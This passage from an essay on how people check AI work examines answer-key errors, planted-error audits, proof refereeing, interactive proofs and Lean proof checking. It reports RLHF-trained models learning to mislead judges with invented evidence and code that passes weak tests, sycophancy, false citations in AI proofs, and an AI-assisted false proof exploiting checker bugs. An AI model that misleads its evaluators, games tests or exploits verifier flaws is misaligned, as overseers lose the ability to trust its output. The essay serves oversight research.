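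Failing to find a contradiction in an answer is evidence that the answer is right only to the extent that the search would have exposed a wrong one. Suppose a tester checks 400 answers from a model that gets 300 of them right. If she finds contradictions in half of the 100 wrong answers, 350 answers remain, and 300 of those are right. She can then be 86% confident in any remaining answer, up from 75%. But if the subject is too difficult for her and she finds contradictions in only 10 of the wrong answers, 390 remain, and her confidence should rise only to 77%.

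Some increase in confidence is therefore reasonable even when an answer turns out to be wrong, but an increase in average confidence across all wrong answers is harder to justify. In the example where the tester exposes only 10 of 100 wrong answers, her confidence falls to zero for those 10 and rises to 77% for the other 90, so her average falls from 75% to 69%. Even a poor researcher should expect to lose some confidence in wrong answers on average if she correctly judges the strength of her evidence. The participants' confidence rose instead, which suggests that they gave too much weight to evidence that agreed with the model. However, the experiment had only 12 such questions, and for some of them the easiest material to find online may have favoured the wrong answer.

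Recchia and colleagues showed experts the research questions that GPT-4 wrote, and the experts judged only 39% of them likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. In the first batch of participants, people who received these questions did slightly worse than those who did not. One participant checked each of GPT-4's points, found that they all agreed with its answer, and accepted it. But the points a model selects may well be the ones it is right about.

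Hiding the model's answer from the tester might reduce the bias, but will not always be possible. Recchia and colleagues point out that testers can often guess what a model would say. For example, a tester judging whether a powerful model really shares its developers' aims already knows that it claims to, and she probably also knows that it is right about most things.

Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that these results have limits. The judges were lay people, and experts might resist the bias better. Every question had only two possible answers. The oversight methods were among the simplest possible, and the experiments did not test debates of several rounds, for example. The main experiment also used a model from 2023, and current models are far more capable. But Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which people judging a frontier model did better with a more elaborate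 method than with open consultancy. A method meant to improve human oversight should at least do better than simply believing the model.

### Training a model on human approval

People's mistakes matter more if developers train models on people's verdicts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect human ratings of a model's answers and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people sometimes approve wrong answers that look right, this process rewards the model for producing them.

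In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to answer questions about QuALITY stories and to write short programs. People then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The judges had three minutes for each story question and ten minutes for each program, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

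After the model was trained, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of its answers, depending on the task, but the share that were correct barely rose. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% for story questions with one reward model, from 47% to 70% with another, and from 30% to 48% for programs.

Training changed the models' wrong answers in ways that explain this. Before training, a model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which people noticed. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more convincing. The programs became harder to read, so people relied more on running a few simple tests. Wrong programs usually failed the first of these tests before training, but could pass all of them afterward. The researchers had rewarded the programming model for passing the benchmark's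 two easiest tests, as a stand-in for human judges, who also tended to write only a couple of simple tests.

Later work has weakened this evidence considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models were not given the stories, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was. The model being trained was given only the beginning of each story, which in about 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. This training could hardly teach the model to answer correctly, so it is not surprising that it learned to be persuasive.

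Chandna and colleagues then repeated one version of the story experiment with a newer model, the full stories and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of correctness. They did not repeat the part with human judges or rerun the programming experiment, in which they had found less severe problems. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that the original experiment shows how strong this effect is in ordinary training.

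Their criticism seems right, and it limits the original result without making it irrelevant. People did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, and the experiment shows that a model can learn to persuade when whoever rewards it cannot see what makes an answer correct. Wen's team told the critics that they had limited the information on purpose, because real judges often lack the time to check long documents. Developers ought not to train a model to read stories under that limit, but a person grading a proof she cannot follow is in a similar position, since she too can reward only what looks right to her.

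Other evidence supports this result. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user rather than tell the truth. They found that human raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and that optimising a model for predicted preferences sometimes made it less truthful. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering.

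### When good style stops being a sign of good work

People who cannot check an argument in full often judge it partly by how it is written. This used to work fairly well among human mathematicians because, as Terence Tao explained in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* in 2026, a terrible mathematician would also be a terrible mathematical writer and would emphasise the wrong things. Tao said AI "has broken that signal", because a model can write a wrong proof in the style of a good mathematician.

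Software reviewers have a similar problem. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis (2026) observes that human programmers make mistakes for many reasons, such as overload or a misunderstood specification, and that a reviewer who thinks differently can often spot the mistakes. A language model produces code by predicting what is likely to come next, so even its faulty code tends to look plausible.

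Spinellis also points out that programmers who change unfamiliar code themselves have to understand it first, or the change will probably not work. But a reviewer can approve an AI's change that passes the automatic checks while wrongly believing she understands it.

Reviewers' confidence is a poor measure of how well they review. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), which followed people's use of AI over three rounds of data collection, found that participants' confidence in their ability to verify solutions exceeded their actual ability by 32 percentage points. An organisation that relies on human reviewers needs to measure their accuracy in some other way.

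### Planting errors to measure a reviewer

One way is to put known errors into the work and count how many the reviewers find. Suppose a company has a long AI-written report and plants 20 errors in it. The reviewers, who don't know where these are, find 12 of them and also find 9 errors that nobody planted. They caught 12/20, or 60%, of the planted errors. If they caught the same share of the real ones, then the 9 they found are 60% of the total:

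estimated real errors = 9 ÷ (12/20) = 15

The report therefore contained about 15 real errors, and the reviewers missed about 6. This method is useful because nobody has to know the real errors in advance. The estimate is rough, since a different set of 20 planted errors might have given a different result. Finding 12 out of 20 is consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from about 40% to 80%, which would mean between about 11 and 23 real errors. Planting more errors would narrow the range.

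The test has to include sound work as well as flawed work, because a reviewer who calls every page faulty will catch every planted error. It should also ask reviewers to say what is wrong. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents five datasets built for this purpose, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming, and a mixture of law, surgery and Lojban. They contain correct and flawed solutions, and experts have marked or described the error in most of the flawed ones. AI models made some of the errors on their own. The researchers asked a model to insert others, which experts then reviewed and sometimes rewrote. Experts also wrote some of the flawed solutions themselves.

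The researchers used these datasets to test AI models as reviewers, but people could take the same test. Each reviewer gets two scores, one for deciding whether a solution is flawed and one for finding the flaw. The second score matters more, because a tester who rejected Proof 4 only because she disliked its notation would have given the right verdict but would accept the same mistake in a neater proof. One part of the programming dataset consists of similar arguments, which contain the correct verdict on whether a program works but fail to identify what is actually wrong.

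The calculation assumes that the real errors are about as easy to find as the planted ones. Suppose the report contains 30 real errors, of which 15 resemble the planted ones and 15 are too subtle for these reviewers to notice. The reviewers still catch 12 of the 20 planted errors and 9 of the real ones, so the company still concludes that they missed 6, when they actually missed 21. Planting more errors of the same kind would make the company more confident in its estimate without making the estimate more accurate.

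This is likely to happen when the system is more capable than the person who plants the errors. The algebra tester could plant a missing 1, as in Proof 2, but she wouldn't think to plant the error in Proof 4, because she doesn't know it is an error. A more capable model could plant subtler errors for her, but someone would have to confirm that each one was an error. The experts who did this for *FindTheFlaws* could confirm only errors they could recognise.

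Real errors also tend to be harder to find than planted ones because somebody has usually removed the easy ones. An author corrects the mistakes she notices before handing over her work, and a developer who trains a model on human approval discourages the mistakes that people notice, but planted errors haven't been filtered in either way.

*Tampered ML* (2026) tests whether AI models can tell a sound research design from a copy with a single planted flaw, and it describes its scores as optimistic for a related reason. The models miss many of the flaws even though they can compare the two versions side by side. Real research designs may have several weaknesses, and they come without a sound copy for comparison. Real errors will usually be harder to find than planted ones, and when they are, the company should treat its six missed errors as a minimum.

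## Exams written and marked by experts

A tester can plant only the errors she recognises, so an organisation testing a very capable system will look for the best experts it can find. These experts can write an exam with an answer key, or they can read each answer and judge whether it is right.

### Mistakes in the key

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists in theoretical physics for unpublished problems with answers that were easy to check but hard to guess. They collected 50, on subjects from fluid flow to black holes. Without AI, a world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less, while physicists in neighbouring specialties would need much longer. The researchers adapted the questions to have numerical answers, so a marker only had to compare numbers.

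OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run its own programs, got 49 of the 50 problems right at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but then consulted the experts about those problems. Each expert's solution contained a subtle error, and once the expert had corrected it, the model's answer turned out to be right.

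The problem that Astra failed was to find a differential equation whose solution matched a plotted curve. Chandra and colleagues concede that the intended solution "involves some play on the terms in the prompt", so the problem itself may be partly at fault. Two other problems did not specify a convention, so they widened the answer key to accept the conventions the models had used.

When the experts rechecked their solutions, they knew that a very capable model disagreed with them. Lay reviewers in that position tend to side with the model, but a specialist can redo the calculation to check the answer. Rechecking only the answers marked wrong is a more lasting weakness, because it can raise the model's score but never lower it. If an expert and the model had made the same mistake, the model's answer would have been marked correct and not rechecked.

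### When a disagreement is the key's fault

Suppose an exam has 1,000 questions and the key is wrong on 50 of them (5%). A system errs on 20% of questions, independently of the key's errors. It gets 40 of those 50 questions right, and the marker counts all 40 as mistakes. It also gets 190 of the other 950 questions wrong. Of the 230 answers that the marker counts as mistakes, 40 (17%) are therefore correct.

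If the system improves until it errs on only 2% of questions, it will be right on 49 of the 50 where the key is wrong, and wrong on 19 of the other 950. The key is then wrong in 49 of 68 disagreements, or 72%. The system scores only about 93%, although it answers 98% of the questions correctly.

In general, if the key is wrong on a share e of the questions and the system on a share m, then

share of disagreements that are the key's fault ≈ e(1 − m) ÷ [e(1 − m) + m(1 − e)]

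This share is half when m = e. Once the system makes fewer mistakes than the people who wrote the key, most of the disagreements come from errors in the key rather than in the system's answers.

The formula ignores questions that the machine and the key both get wrong, 10 in the first example and 1 in the second. If the two wrong answers differ, the marker sees a disagreement. If they are the same, the marker accepts the machine's answer as right, and comparing it with the key again will never reveal the mistake.

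The formula also assumes that the errors are independent, which is doubtful because some questions are hard for everyone. If half of the improved system's 20 errors fall on questions where the key is also wrong, then only the key is wrong on 40 questions and only the system on 10, so the key's share of these disagreements rises from 72% to 80%. For the weaker system, overlap lowers the key's share, from 17% to 11% if 30 of the system's 200 errors coincide with the key's.

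*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the answer key is at fault in practice. Faculty members and graduate researchers reviewed six widely used physics exams for AI models, each working in their own subfield. For four of the exams, they reviewed only questions on which the marking system had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol, another OpenAI model. They then decided whether the fault lay with the model, the question or its reference answer, or the marking.

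One of these exams was the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions written by experts. The marking system had rejected the model's answers to 98 questions. The reviewers found a defective question or reference answer in 86 of these cases and a marking error in another 4, leaving 8 real mistakes by the model. Across all six exams, the model was at fault in 19 of 308 cases.

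Many of the other faults were mundane. One marking program gave no credit for the answer P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity. One question asked for the energy of a magnetic system without saying which of two standard conventions to use, which give energies that differ by a factor of four. The experts could still recognise real errors. In one problem, the model correctly worked out the numbers 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the numbers.

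At least 43% of the 202 physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam were defective, far more than the 5% in the example above. After the reviewers removed the defective questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47% to 79%. The two scores come from different sets of questions, and the reviewers had not checked the answers that the marking system accepted, so they could have missed errors shared by the model and the answer key. Specialist researchers had written a 50-question exam on condensed-matter theory, the physics of solids and liquids. The same reviewers checked every question in that exam, including those the model had answered correctly, and had to repair 29 and discard one.

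### Tests that reject working code

In programming, the answer key is usually a set of automatic tests. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks taken from real problem reports in open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code from before the repair, and it passes if its own repair satisfies tests it cannot see. To build the collection in 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three judging each one independently, and kept those that seemed fair.

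That review missed many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests accepted only one particular way of writing the repair. For example, one set of tests called a function named `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the task description, and many working repairs failed as a result. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the task description.

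The auditors chose tasks that were difficult for a model, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole collection. But it amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%, and the best scores had recently risen only from 75% to 81%. That slowdown was therefore partly due to the tests, not just the limits of the models.

Passing results had become unreliable too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning trace showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's published release notes. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory.

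OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. The best models had passed 80% of the tasks. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests too weak to catch an incomplete repair, so the model could have passed them with code that did not fully work.

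Even with an answer key fixed in advance, experts still have to judge the results. They need to decide whether the system or the key is right when a strong system disagrees with it, and to check some of the answers that match the key.

### Marking proofs without a key

A theorem may have many different proofs, so examiners cannot mark a proof by comparing it with a reference answer. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, has tried having experts read the proofs instead. For its first batch, in February 2026, the organisers published ten problems from their own research. They had solved the problems but had not published the solutions, so a model could not have memorised them. Anyone could try the problems for a week with any AI system, and mathematicians discussed the results on a message board.

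Moskowitz's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* reports that the systems collectively solved at least six of the ten problems, but that some of the submitted proofs were nearly impossible to check. It was also hard to tell how much people had helped. OpenAI said that for some problems, people had picked the best of a few attempts to submit. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that OpenAI, after consulting experts, thought at least six of its proofs were probably correct, but that mathematicians then found possible holes in at least one of those six.

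The organisers ran the second batch much more strictly. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten new problems from different fields. Each had an unpublished human proof of at most eight pages that another expert had checked. The organisers themselves ran four AI systems on the problems, with a 24-hour limit and no human help. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own, and the other three were university teams' programs that repeatedly called existing models. The systems produced 39 proofs, because one returned no answer to one problem.

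Thirty mathematicians met at Harvard for two days in June to read proofs written by AI systems. Two or three specialists refereed each proof without knowing which system had written it, and the organisers combined their reports into a single grade for that proof.

| Grade | Meaning | Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Only matters of style remain | 5 |
| Minor revisions | Any errors are easy to correct, or the citations are inadequate | 12 |
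| Major revisions | Repairing a flaw would take significant work | 3 |
| Reject | The strategy is not clearly salvageable | 19 |

A revision was minor if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to fix the error without anyone checking the correction, and major otherwise. The first two grades counted as passes. Seventeen proofs passed, covering seven of the ten problems. The best system, built by a team from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, passed on six problems. A Princeton system whose run had technical faults received nine of the 19 rejections.

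The referees caught errors that would have fooled most readers. One problem was to prove that a certain random equation has at most one stable long-run distribution. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed a complete proof, but at the crucial point it cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions with zero probability. Those exceptions were the main difficulty of the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a non-expert would have trouble isolating this error, yet all three referees recommended rejection. Proof 4 contains the same kind of mistake.

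On another problem, the same model quoted a theorem that was essentially the one it had been asked to prove. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem, but that paper contains no such theorem. In a third case, the referees found nothing mathematically wrong with the Princeton system's argument until the end, where an unjustified claim was supposed to complete the proof, so a referee who had checked only most of the argument might have passed it.

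The proofs often covered routine steps in great detail and hard ones too briefly, sometimes with a remark that a claim followed from "standard arguments". A reader can save time by going straight to the hardest step, but only if she knows which step that is. This is one reason the project needed specialists in each field rather than any thirty good mathematicians.

Specialists did not always agree, and in three cases they differed more over how much a fault mattered than over whether it was there. A proof about matroids, which generalise the idea of independence in algebra, relied on a "fact" for which it cited two papers, but one proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a long time looking for a proof of it. They debated whether the gap called for major revisions or rejection, and the organisers chose rejection. Three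 referees recommended major revisions for a proof about von Neumann algebras, which are used in quantum theory, but one of them placed it on the border of rejection. On a problem in computability theory, one referee called a proof essentially flawless and another asked for minor revisions, mainly because the wording was hard to follow.

Agreement between referees does not show that they found every error. Nobody planted errors in the proofs, so the second batch gives no estimate of how many flawed proofs the referees passed. The referees could also compare each submission with a human proof, which would not exist for an open problem. The human proof showed them where the difficulty lay and, in two cases, that the answer a system was trying to prove was false.

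By the third batch, in October, the systems had improved considerably. First Proof (2026) reports that the best one solved nine of ten problems, and that every problem was solved by at least one system. Human proofs could now be up to twelve pages long. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) explains that referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, which distinguishes a correct but badly written proof from a wrong one. Wrong answers received negative scores, to encourage systems to submit nothing when they had no proof. The referees found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, and a missing or false citation makes a proof slower to check.

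### More proofs than referees

Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, told Moskowitz that a main finding of the second batch was "how hard it is to check these solutions". Thirty people spent two days checking 39 proofs, or about a day and a half of expert time per proof. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote its ten proofs for $117 in total, taking well under an hour each on average.

That imbalance grew much larger on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. At First Proof's rate, reading all 722 manuscripts would take about 1,100 days of expert time, or seven or eight working weeks for the same thirty referees. The manuscripts may well be longer or harder than First Proof's,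 and nobody has a human proof to compare them with.

According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the papers came with proofs that a computer can check, which removes much of this work. The other 55% would still take about 600 days to check. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). That figure includes only what people found in a day, so it doesn't show how many errors there are.

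The right reader can sometimes work much faster than this average. *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), from the website Proofs and Prompts, collects mathematicians' first responses. One of them, Roman Sauer, recognised a favourite technique of his in two of OpenAI's solutions, though he thought the problems could hardly be more different. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work. People who know a technique this well can go straight to the point where it might fail, but there may be only a handful of them, and every new proof that uses it needs their time.

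### Faults that experts can still see

Outside mathematics, experts can still find clear faults in the work of the best models. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and had people mark the results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), it reports that no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

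Hand marking also revealed a difference that didn't show up in marking with answer keys. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, but on these tasks Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable. The staff were judging work they do themselves, so they knew what a good result looked like and which shortcuts would spoil it. Their standard is partly a matter of taste, and a model with a different but equally good approach might lose marks. But the faults they describe are not subtle, and taste is unlikely to explain all of them.

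This result is compatible with the near-perfect score in theoretical physics. Chandra and colleagues gave models calculations that somebody had already formulated. They point out that choosing a worthwhile question and turning it into a calculation takes other skills, which they think current models lack. A physicist who cannot find a mistake in a model's calculation may therefore still see that the calculation was not worth doing.

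Exams that rely on expert work are also taking more expert time to write. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reports that public models reach up to 27 hours on its new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow tenfold in a year, to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. A person would need well over a year to work through ten such tasks to find out how long they take.

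## Checking a result without repeating the reasoning

Checking an answer sometimes takes far less work than finding it. Someone looking for two whole numbers that multiply to give 8,051 might try dividing it by each prime in turn, and 22 primes would fail before 83 worked. Anyone given 83 and 97 only has to multiply them. The difference in work grows quickly with the size of the number. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole announced that the 21-digit number 2⁶⁷ − 1 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Finding those factors by hand took a great deal of work, but a patient schoolchild could confirm the multiplication in an afternoon.

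The two factors are a certificate for Cole's answer, so the tester doesn't need to know how Cole found them or whether he was good at mathematics.

A claim that a number is prime needs a less obvious certificate, because there are no factors to show. In 1975 Vaughan Pratt showed that every prime has a short one. For 17, the certificate can be the number 3. The tester works out that 3¹⁶ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 17, and that 3⁸ leaves a remainder of 16. By a theorem that goes back to Édouard Lucas, only a prime could give both results. For larger primes, the certificate has to include more numbers. The calculations are easy, but the tester has to understand Lucas's theorem or trust the people who proved it.

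### Checking a product with coin tosses

Some results can be checked without a certificate. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check the multiplication of two matrices using only the answer and some coin tosses.

A matrix is a grid of numbers. To multiply a matrix by a vector, which is a single column of numbers, one takes each row of the matrix, multiplies its entries by the matching entries of the vector, and adds the results. Multiplying a matrix A by a matrix B means doing this for every column of B. If both are square with n rows, the ordinary method takes n³ multiplications.

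Suppose a machine returns a matrix C as the product AB. One round of Freivalds's test goes as follows:

1. The tester makes a vector r by tossing a coin for each entry and writing 0 or 1.
2. She works out Br, and then A(Br).
3. She works out Cr.
4. She rejects C if the two results differ.

If C really is AB, the results always agree. For an example of a wrong answer, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). Their product has the rows (4, 6) and (10, 12), but the machine returns a C with the rows (4, 6) and (10, 13). There are four vectors the tester might choose:

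| r | A(Br) | Cr | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | pass |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | pass |
| (0, 1) | (6, 12) | (6, 13) | reject |
| (1, 1) | (10, 22) | (10, 23) | reject |

Two of the four expose the error, so this C survives one round with probability 1/2. No wrong matrix of any size can do better. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has some entry d, in row i and column j, that is not zero. Row i of Dr is then

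d × rⱼ + (terms that do not involve rⱼ).

Changing rⱼ from 0 to 1 changes this total by d, whatever the other coin tosses were, so at most one of the two values makes the total zero. The tester sees a difference whenever the total is not zero. A wrong C therefore passes one round with probability at most 1/2, and 20 independent rounds with probability at most (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

For matrices with 1,000 rows, the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications. Each round of the test takes at most 3 million, so 20 rounds take at most 60 million, about a seventeenth as many.

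The bound holds for every error, including one that a superior system picks because it is hard to notice. This is much better than planting errors in a report, where the measured catch rate applies only if the real errors resemble the planted ones. But the system must not learn the coin tosses before it answers. If it knew that the tester would use r = (1, 0), it could put anything in the second column of C without being caught.

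### Questioning a stronger machine

A tester can also use random questions to check a claim about something she cannot see. Suppose a colour-blind tester has two balls that look identical to her, and a machine reports that they have different colours. She shows the machine one ball in each hand, puts both behind her back, and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. Then she brings them out and asks whether she swapped them. The machine can answer correctly every time if the colours differ, but it can only guess if the balls are identical. Its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

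This can be reconciled with Mahran's result that a judge cannot establish finer discrimination than her own, because the tester marks the replies by whether she made a swap, which she knows, and not by colour. After 20 correct replies she can be confident that the balls differ, but she still does not know which one is red.

Computer scientists call this kind of exchange an interactive proof. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985, as did László Babai independently. A verifier who can toss coins but has little time for calculation questions a prover of unlimited ability, whom she does not trust. The method has to offer two guarantees:

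- Completeness: if the statement is true, an honest prover can lead the verifier to accept it with high probability.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, no prover can make her accept it except with a small probability, whatever replies it gives.

An example with some arithmetic shows how a verifier can check a calculation that is too long for her. Let f(x, y) = 3xy + 2x + y. The prover reports that the values of f add up to 9 when x and y each take the values 0 and 1. The verifier could add the four values herself (0, 1, 2 and 6), but with 100 variables there would be 2¹⁰⁰ of them. So she proceeds one variable at a time:

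1. The prover adds f(x, 0) and f(x, 1) and sends the result as a formula, 7x + 1.
2. The verifier tries x = 0 and x = 1 in the formula. It gives 1 and 8, which add up to 9, as they should.
3. She picks x at random from a million whole numbers. Suppose she gets 5. The formula gives 36, so f(5, 0) and f(5, 1) ought to add up to 36.
4. The prover sends a formula for f(5, y), which is 16y + 10. It gives 10 and 26, which add up to 36.
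5. She picks y at random and gets 4. The formula gives 74. She works out f(5, 4) herself, also gets 74, and accepts.

A prover that reported a total of 10 would have to start by sending a false formula, because the true one gives 9. Both formulas describe straight lines, and two different lines meet at no more than one point. Unless the verifier happens to pick that point, the prover has to defend another false total in the next round. This continues until the last step, when she calculates a value of f herself. With 100 variables, none of them squared, she needs 100 rounds, and a false total goes undetected with probability at most 100 in a million.

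Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised this method, and in 1990 Adi Shamir used it to prove that every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory has an interactive proof, even if solving it would take an extremely long time. "Moderate" here means that the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For example, in a board game with a limited number of moves, a perfect player could convince a beginner that the first player can force a win, without the beginner exploring every possible game.

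The theorem assumes an ideal prover, which may have to do an impossible amount of work, and it applies only to questions with an exact mathematical definition. It still shows that no general principle prevents a weak judge from checking a much stronger reasoner, and it has inspired theories of how two AI models might debate before such a judge.

### How Lean checks a proof

In mathematics, a formal proof can serve as a certificate for a theorem. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the basic rules of logic. Checking a proof this way takes so many steps that people use a computer. The most popular program for this among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft in 2013.

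A slide presentation called *Lean* gives the example of proving that 3 is odd. It defines a number n as odd if there is a whole number k with n = 2k + 1, so the proof has to supply a k that works for 3. The Lean proof checker accepts a proof that supplies 1, because 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, and rejects one that supplies 2, because 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

Lean's kernel, a small program, gives this verdict by checking whether each step follows from definitions, earlier theorems and axioms. Other parts of Lean, or an AI model, can produce the proof by any means, including guesswork, and the kernel checks it in the same way. Authors can also build on Mathlib, a shared library which, according to Hales, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

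Every proof rests on axioms, so an author could cheat by adding a convenient one. Lean also lets authors write "sorry" in place of an unfinished proof. *Did you prove it?*, a set of guidelines from the Lean community, therefore tells people to print the list of axioms on which a theorem depends. The list should contain at most three axioms. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, another lets a proof pick an object from any non-empty collection, and the third lets a proof treat equivalent objects as the same. If "sorry" appears on the list, part of the proof is missing.

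Checking a proof in this way doesn't require anyone to understand all of it. The mathematician Peter Scholze had small lingering doubts about one of his own proofs. According to slides from Lean (2026), a team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof with only minor corrections, and also simplified it, without fully understanding it.

Lean proofs may also protect readers from errors in papers written by AI. In a post on the Xena blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard notes that none of the three manuscripts OpenAI withdrew in October came with Lean code. This is weak evidence, because about 55% of the manuscripts in that release had no Lean code, so three chosen at random would all have lacked it about one time in six.

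### A false proof that passed

The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about a simple rule for generating whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check one part of a complicated kind of definition, and that the disproof exploited this. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a plain contradiction, from which anything would follow. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of the report.

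Programmers have also written independent kernels for Lean, in the hope that one will catch errors that another misses. The false disproof also passed an out-of-date version of one of these kernels, nanoda. Nanoda checked the part that Lean's kernel ignored, but it had a different bug, which its developers had fixed a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. The disproof triggered both bugs. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

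If two kernels each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly accepting a proof, and the chances were independent, both would accept it one time in a million. That calculation would be reasonable for accidental errors, but it does not apply to an AI system that searches for a proof until both kernels accept one, since the search may lead it to the bugs. Freivalds's test avoids this problem because the tester tosses the coins after the system has answered, whereas anyone can read a kernel's code in advance.

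Lean's developers responded by proving properties of the kernels themselves. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche, which Anthropic's Claude models wrote under close human supervision. It comes with a proof that it can never accept a contradiction if a certain standard form of set theory is consistent. The proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche, but a fault could still arise in the software that runs it. The developers therefore wrote a second version, con-ron, in another programming language, where the same fault is very unlikely to occur.

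Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, which makes the argument look circular. *Hindustan Times' Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* considers the wider worry that one computer is checking another's work. It answers that Claude is statistical, whereas a proof checker applies strict rules, and that versions of Lean's kernel exist in several programming languages, so people can check one against another. This answer is good but incomplete. A false theorem could pass only if several programs had faults that allowed it, and people can keep inspecting these programs long after the proof has appeared.

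### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the distribution of the prime numbers. It is about the zeta function, which equals the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … for numbers s above 1. Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other point where it equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2.

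Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude and released the proof, about 17 million lines of Lean, on 20 November 2026. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A person who read 1,000 lines a day for 250 days a year would need about 68 years to read the Lean version.

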